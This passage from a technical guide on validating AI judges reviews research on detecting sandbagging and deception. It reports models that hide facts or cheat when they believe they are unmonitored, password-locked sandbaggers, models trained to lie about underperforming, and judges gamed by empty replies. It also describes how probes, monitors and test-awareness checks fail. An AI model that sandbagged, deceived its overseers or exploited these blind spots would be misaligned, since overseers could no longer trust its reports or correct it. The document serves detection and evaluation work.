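*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for models that behave well only when they think someone is watching. None of 13 open-weight reasoning models did so reliably, so the researchers instructed two of them, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1, to pursue a hidden goal only when unobserved. In one test, Kimi K2.6 was a sales assistant with a hidden goal of maximising sales. Even after reading a memo that monitoring was down, it withheld damaging facts from customers in only 11% of conversations, and it often suspected a test.

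The researchers then trained the model on invented documents that made the memo credible, and the figure rose to 90%. The figure changed little when the model had no reason to think monitoring was down. On a set of coding tasks, the same method raised DeepSeek V3.1's cheating rate from 16% to 58% without monitoring, but the model never cheated with monitoring on.

A team could adapt this method by training a judge on documents that describe a type of item whose verdicts nobody checks, then comparing its verdicts on the same items with and without that label. The team would need access to train the judge, and the training may change more than the judge's beliefs. For example, on another set of coding tasks, Kimi K2.6's rate of cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32% after the training. Finding no difference in verdicts would also be weak evidence that the judge isn't underperforming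 on purpose, because it may not have believed the documents.

A score well below chance, like some of those on TASTE, can reveal hidden knowledge, because getting that many answers wrong requires information about the correct ones. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from tests that neuropsychologists use to detect people faking an impairment. Such a score doesn't prove that a model underperformed on purpose, since the models tested on TASTE may have valued different things than the researchers did.

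A model can also underperform without scoring below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers told small models to underperform. None of the 12 combinations they tested scored significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B followed the instruction mainly by favouring certain positions in the list of options, choosing E or F 58% of the time. Shuffling the options can expose that habit, but not a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one.

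### An auditing game

UK AISI tested several detection methods in a game between two teams. The red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, and the blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. These two models were "password-locked", meaning that they performed worse unless particular text appeared in the prompt. The red team could use the password to confirm that the hidden ability was still there. Models trained to show a known fault are called model organisms.

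The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
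| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing by coin toss would have got two or three right on average. The percentages the team gave may overstate how sure it was, since it could win only by giving at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model.

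Cedar had learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and its mistakes looked natural. After the first phase, the blue team named it as the only model it would deploy. Harmless oddities in other models looked like evidence of sandbagging. An AI agent helping with the analysis found Baobab's score of 49.9% suspicious because it looked like a deliberate attempt to score exactly half. Yew was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team expected it to perform better than the reference because it was larger.

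Different prompts did not separate the groups either, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. It worked better to train a suspect repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. This restored Cedar's hidden ability on the tasks the blue team tried, which is how the team caught it. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train Oak on hacking tasks. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

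A large improvement does not prove sandbagging, because an honest model can also learn from an example. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions. The gain may also be larger than the amount of sandbagging, since Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and recommend training models on the task before measuring their ability. An evaluator would be trained on cases with reference labels and, if it is a judge that explains itself, on good explanations too. The team would then validate the trained version on different labelled cases and deploy that version.

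This approach is weakest where an evaluator's verdicts are hardest to check. Training Cedar on one task usually restored its ability on others, but Cedar sandbagged on nearly every task. Training Oak on other tasks barely changed its sandbagging on hacking tasks. Similarly, a monitor that misreports only attacks too subtle for experts to label could keep misreporting them after training on obvious attacks.

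### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on examples with known answers, such as honest and dishonest statements, and then apply it to new cases. They need access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and training examples similar enough to the behaviour they want to find.

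In the auditing game, probes for deception correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the probes detected no more deception in Oak when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that such detectors vary between models and transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another.

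*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), another UK AISI study, measured how much worse detectors perform when a model has learned to lie through training. It tested four detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 model organisms. One organism underperformed on mathematics questions in English and denied doing so. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing scores 0.50.

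| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.65 means the catch rate is only 30 points above the false-alarm rate. The choice of threshold explains part of the fall. The first probe in the table still gave lies higher scores than honest answers about 75% of the time, but its threshold had been set on ordinary conversations and no longer separated the two. Errors in setting thresholds can also make a detector look better than it is. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code for an earlier probe, its catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%.

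The fourth detector, a judge that read the model's reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. It scored this high partly because the researchers had discarded any answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which left the judge with unusually clear evidence. They did this to make sure that the false answers were lies rather than mistakes.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for such detectors. A detector could contribute a clue to a wider audit, which still seems plausible, or it could support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% confidence", which current detectors cannot do. A team could reasonably investigate a judge further because a probe gave it a high score, but should not trust a judge because its score was low.

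### Would a real sandbagger behave like a trained one?

Most of the evidence on detection comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to misbehave, which may differ from a model that came to sandbag by itself. Taylor and colleagues point to differences that could make such a model easier or harder to detect. The models they trained to sandbag had learned when to underperform as a reflex and did not need to reason about it. A model without that reflex might have to work out which tasks to fail and how, and a monitor could read that reasoning. But password-locked models do not resist training, whereas a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might perform well whenever it recognised training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

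A model organism trained to lie may not actually be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat it without believing anything about it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence of hidden beliefs in most of them. When a lie detector fails on one of these models, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

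They used indirect tasks to test some of their own organisms for beliefs. One organism had learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. Organisms of this type built on the better of the two base models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of unfamiliar tasks, which is good evidence that the belief affects behaviour. However, they learned the belief from records of their own base model following instructions, and a belief that arose in another way might look different inside the model.

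Another approach is to make the organisms harder to expose. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes organisms trained to withstand specific methods, including ten rounds of questioning by another model and a short period of general training. These organisms test a method harder than password-locked models do.

Failures on model organisms are therefore more informative than successes. The auditing game showed that a model can underperform without leaving clues that a capable team will find, so finding nothing suspicious in a judge's answers is weak evidence that it is honest. Training from a single example succeeded, which shows that the method can work, but not that it would work on a model that resists it. The experiment also can't provide a detection rate, because it had only one blue team and ten organisms, including those from an easier practice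 game.

### Awareness of being tested

An evaluator that misreports only in real use must be able to tell real use from a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates three things that researchers often conflate: recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. The evidence is strongest for recognition. Several studies have found that leading models, when asked, can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance.

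Models seldom say unprompted that they might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models. Probes distinguished test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. For individual prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test.

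The probes may partly have detected differences in subject and style between the real conversations and the benchmark questions. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four of the models in the "test" direction, the models generally became more likely to mention being tested. This is some evidence that the direction is related to test awareness, though it may also capture other differences.

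Evidence on whether test awareness changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. But it also cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models in which such edits had little or no effect on their answers.

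The problem already affects assessments of new models. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. A model may know it is being tested without mentioning it, so a low rate of such remarks can't establish that a test is valid.

These experiments concern models that answer questions or carry out tasks, and a judge may have different clues that it is being tested. Its validation set might consist of well-known benchmark questions, contain far more faults than usual, or arrive all at once. A team can check how recognisable the set is by mixing its items with live ones and asking a capable model to sort them. If that model sorts 70% of an even mix correctly, the judge probably can too. A score near 50% is more reassuring, but the judge may detect clues that the other model missed.

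Planting cases with known answers in live traffic tests the evaluator during real use. If it misreports whenever it thinks the work is real and can't pick out the planted cases, it will misreport on those too. This test can still miss misreporting that is rarely triggered. An evaluator that misreports one case in 1,000 has a 74% chance of judging all of 300 planted cases honestly.

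## Reporting a validation and keeping it current

A validation measures one judge, with one prompt and rubric, on material from one period. The measured error rates can become wrong when a vendor updates the judge, developers improve the systems it judges, users ask for new things, or the team edits the rubric.

### What makes a validation go out of date

| Change | Effect on the old figures | When to re-check | What to do |
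| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New judge model | Scores may shift, change order or bunch together | Before switching, and on a schedule in case the vendor gives no notice | Re-run a fixed set of labelled items |
| Better systems to judge | The remaining faults may be harder to spot | At each release | Label a sample of the new system's outputs |
| New kinds of request | The judge works on material that nobody tested it on | When a new topic or language appears, or the rate of flags or abstentions moves | Label a sample of recent traffic |
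| Edited rubric | The judge may apply a different standard | After every edit, including rewording | Re-run the fixed set, and relabel items whose correct verdict has changed |

A newer judge is not always stricter or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models on the same machine-learning proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a set of test items but not clearly so on a wider pool. The new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although it wrote a different, specific explanation for each. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. It found a robust gain in accuracy only between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

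Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If every score moves by a similar amount, the team can recalibrate the scale. If items change order, it has to rescore them, because no conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new order. If the scores bunch together, it should not use the new judge. They class Qwen's change as mainly a scale shift, but 37% of the proposals in its top 30% were also replaced. Some of that turnover is ordinary variation between runs, but a team that selects individual items should probably rescore them anyway. For Mistral the turnover was 59%, not far from the 70% expected from random picks.

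Changing the judge matters most when a fixed threshold triggers an action. Apollo Research (2026) tested judges on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, which included planted failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more severe ratings than Claude Sonnet and Opus. A team that switched between Gemini and either Claude model but kept its threshold would get a different number of alarms from the same sessions.

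Rewording a rubric can change a judge's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt, the spread of the new Mistral's scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the old version's scores hardly changed. The new version still distinguished good code from bad. Teams therefore need to re-check the judge on their own task with the exact prompt they will use.

Changes in the judged systems and in users' requests are harder to notice because the judge stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports that, in its software tests, unchanged judges accepted more failed work as the agents became more capable. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest tracking how often the judge abstains. They describe a shift in this rate as often the first visible symptom of a change in the material or the prompt.

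### Detecting drift with a fixed set of items

If a judge's average score falls from one month to the next, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of expert-labeled items can show which. If its verdicts on those items change by more than they usually vary between runs, the judge has changed.

Suppose a team runs its judge on the same 200 replies every week. One week the judge passes 20 replies that it used to fail and fails two that it used to pass. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 times, so the judge has almost certainly become more lenient. The team should also track the total number of changed verdicts, because 11 changes in each direction would leave the pass rate the same even though 22 verdicts had changed.

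Frequent checks need a stricter standard of evidence than a single check. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated independently every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, gives a method that works however often the team looks. It resembles a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each time the judge re-scores a fixed item, the method updates it. For a change towards leniency, the rule is

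new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(g − q)),

where g measures how far the judge's score is above the human label, q is the average of g at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A second series bets that the judge has become stricter. (Running several series at once requires a higher limit than 20.)

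Li also runs a separate alarm for falling product quality. If the alarm on the fixed items goes off before the product alarm or soon after it, the method attributes the drift to the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. After a change to a stricter prompt, it correctly attributed the drift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test on recent results, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. The 60 successes all involve the same replacement, so they don't show how often the method would detect other updates.

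Running the check on 200 items every week for a year costs about $16 at the price Li reports for a strong judge, $0.00156 per call. Most of the expense is in labelling the items, which is done only once.

The items in a fixed test set should resemble the judge's ordinary work. Gemma's new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on Zhang and Yang's 48 test items, many of which were specially constructed, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool. A fixed set also can't show that the judge is failing on new kinds of material. Detecting that requires fresh expert labels or known faults planted in live traffic.

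### Keeping tuning and test items apart

Teams usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and editing the prompt. If they then report its accuracy on the same items, the figure will be too high, because some edits fit those items by luck.

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 30 labelled items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one prompt will score 93% or higher (at least 28 of 30). The team will choose the prompt with the highest score and expect that accuracy in use, but its true accuracy is still 80%. Similar prompts share many errors, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

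The remedy is to split the labelled items before anyone edits the prompt. The team uses one part to tune the judge, including the rubric's wording, the examples in the prompt and the threshold. It then runs the finished judge once on the other part and reports that result. All items from the same conversation or document should go into the same part, because otherwise the judge could be tested on near-copies of the items used to tune it.

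*Set up a basic judge model*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, follows this order. It tells developers to refine the prompt until the judge's verdicts consistently match people's, then test the judge on new inputs. It suggests tuning on about 10 good outputs and 20 bad ones, with failures ranging from obvious to subtle. A set that size is useful for finding mistakes but too small to measure error rates. If a judge catches 18 of 20 bad outputs, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

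If the judge fails the test and the team edits the prompt in response, the test items have become tuning items, and the next test needs new ones. Zhang and Yang faced the same problem because they had set the thresholds for their drift check after seeing some of their data, so they froze the thresholds and tried them on two later pairs of models. The check gave the expected diagnosis both times, but two pairs is a small sample.

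### Training a system to please the judge

A judge can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still be a poor target for training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 deserves and gets full marks, and another one in 1,000 gets them only because it contains a phrase the judge overrates. A test on 500 random answers will probably include none of the overrated ones. But if training favours answers with full marks, half of the answers it favours will be overrated, and the model may learn to use the phrase more easily than it learns to write good answers.

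Researchers saw this effect before language models became common judges. In 2020 an OpenAI team trained a model to write summaries that scored well with a reward model. Beyond a certain point, further training raised the scores but people liked the summaries less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human raters, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. When they picked the best of n answers, the true gain followed the curve

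gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain rises until d = α/2β, then falls, and at d = α/β it is gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers.

Recent work has found similar failures with language models as judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the model learned to reply with little more than an opening such as "Thought process:". The judge was supposed to compare each reply with a reference answer but often passed these empty ones. The medical training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, described earlier, are another example.

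Light optimisation against a judge may do less harm. Zhang and Yang had models revise proposals over six rounds and detected no moderate or large gain that was specific to one judge. Each call started afresh, so the result doesn't cover systems that carry what they learn about the judge from one round to the next. Six rounds are also far fewer than the hundreds of steps in a typical training run.

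To re-validate the judge, a team should save outputs from several points in training and have experts label a sample from each, such as 100 answers from the start and 100 from the end. The experts should not see the judge's verdicts or know which point an output came from.

| Invented example | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the judge passes | 60 | 90 |
| Of those, answers experts also pass | 55 | 58 |
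| Of those, answers experts fail | 5 | 32 |

The judge's pass rate has risen by 30 points, but almost all of the additional passes are bad answers. The team should return to the last point at which the experts' ratings were still improving, and use some of the overrated answers to tune the judge. It also has to check outputs from the next training run, because that run may expose a different weakness. A judge from another model family can give an early warning between rounds of labelling, but it will miss errors that both judges share.

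The same check is worthwhile even when nobody trains a model on the verdicts, because a developer who edits an agent's prompt until its score rises, or picks the best-scoring of many answers, is also optimising against the judge.

### Three published procedures

Rao and Callison-Burch offer an eleven-item checklist for reporting agreement. Norman and colleagues give a five-step protocol to follow before using a judge. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit that Google published in October 2026.

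| | Rao and Callison-Burch | Norman and colleagues | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement corrected for chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misses and false alarms reported separately | Yes | No | No |
| Rates of ties and abstentions | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated runs | No | At least three | Yes |
| Answers shown in both orders | No | Yes | No |
| More than one test set | No | At least two benchmarks | No |
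| More than one judge | Only how to report it | No | Yes |
| Scheduled re-check on labelled items | No | No | No |

The checklist is the most useful of the three for readers of a validation, because it lets them interpret the figures and needs little beyond counts the team already has. For example, if every answer in the sample meets a criterion, a correlation for that criterion is undefined. Under the checklist, the team reports the counts and marks the statistic "NA" instead of dropping the criterion or entering zero. But the checklist assumes the human labels are reliable, and it doesn't require any test of bias.

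Norman and colleagues' protocol checks for bias mainly in judges that choose between two answers. A judge that marks one answer at a time can't be tested by swapping the order of the answers. If a judge gives nearly identical verdicts in repeated runs, the protocol also requires its position bias to be below 0.10. This limit is lenient, since a judge could choose the answer in one position almost 60% of the time and still meet it. The protocol runs the repeats at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1, so a team should test the setting it will use. The protocol also doesn't require any labels from the team's own task.

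Google starts its audit by scoring the same output several times, and treats large swings in the score as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. The new Mistral would probably do well on this test, because it gives almost everything the same score. Google then compares the judge with experts, which should expose that fault. Finally, Google uses a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and runs at least two models on the same output.

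Google suggests that comparing the models can reveal deterioration without immediate human review. This works if only one changes, but two models that make the same mistakes will continue to agree. In the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

None of the three procedures requires a check on outputs optimised against the judge, or an expiry date for the validation. A separate Google post from October 2026 comes closer. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, it advises developers of AI agents to keep a set of expert-written test cases and use it continually, since updates to models and tools can change an agent's behaviour. The same routine would suit judges. In one of Google's tests, a judge wrongly failed three runs because it was given only the agents'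 final answers, so a judge's test set should also record what the judge is given.

### A specimen report

The report below is for the train company's refund judge described earlier, which checks a chatbot's replies against the refund policy. The figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The judge did well on average but failed two tests, and the conditions of use are based on those failures.

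| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Judge | Model X, version 2.1, temperature 0, prompt 7, rubric 3. It sees the customer's question, the reply and the refund policy. |
| Purpose | Flag replies that misstate the policy, so that staff can correct them. Estimate the monthly share of faulty replies. |
| Labels | Two refund specialists labelled each reply without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled differences. Before that, the two agreed on 97.0% of replies (kappa 0.73). |
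| Sample | 1,000 random English replies from October 2026, each from a different conversation. 60 were faulty. The team had tuned the prompt on 120 replies from September. |
| Catch rate | 51 of 60, or 85% (74% to 92%) |
| False-alarm rate | 28 of 940, or 3.0% (2.1% to 4.3%) |
| Precision | 51 of 79, or 65% (54% to 74%) |
| Agreement with labels | 96.3% (kappa 0.71) |
| Abstentions | 9 of 1,000, counted as flags |
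| Repeated runs | Same verdict in all five runs on 197 of 200 replies |
| Planted faults caught | Reversed meanings 40 of 40, wrong values 39 of 40, unsupported additions 37 of 40 |
| Tests failed | Omissions: caught 22 of 40, or 55% (40% to 69%), against a target of 80%. Welsh replies: flagged 7 of 20 correct ones, or 35% (18% to 57%), against a limit of 10%. |
| Not tested | Replies written to fool the judge, and conversations of more than ten messages |
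| Conditions of use | English replies only. A separate program checks that each reply mentions the £5 deduction, the 28-day limit and the booking number. Nobody may use the verdicts to train the chatbot or choose its prompt. |
| Weekly check | The judge re-scores 200 fixed replies. The team investigates any shift that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 checks. |
| Early re-validation | Any change to the judge, prompt, rubric, chatbot or refund policy, or a new topic that exceeds 5% of requests |
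| Completed | 27 November 2026 |
| Next full check | 26 February 2027 |
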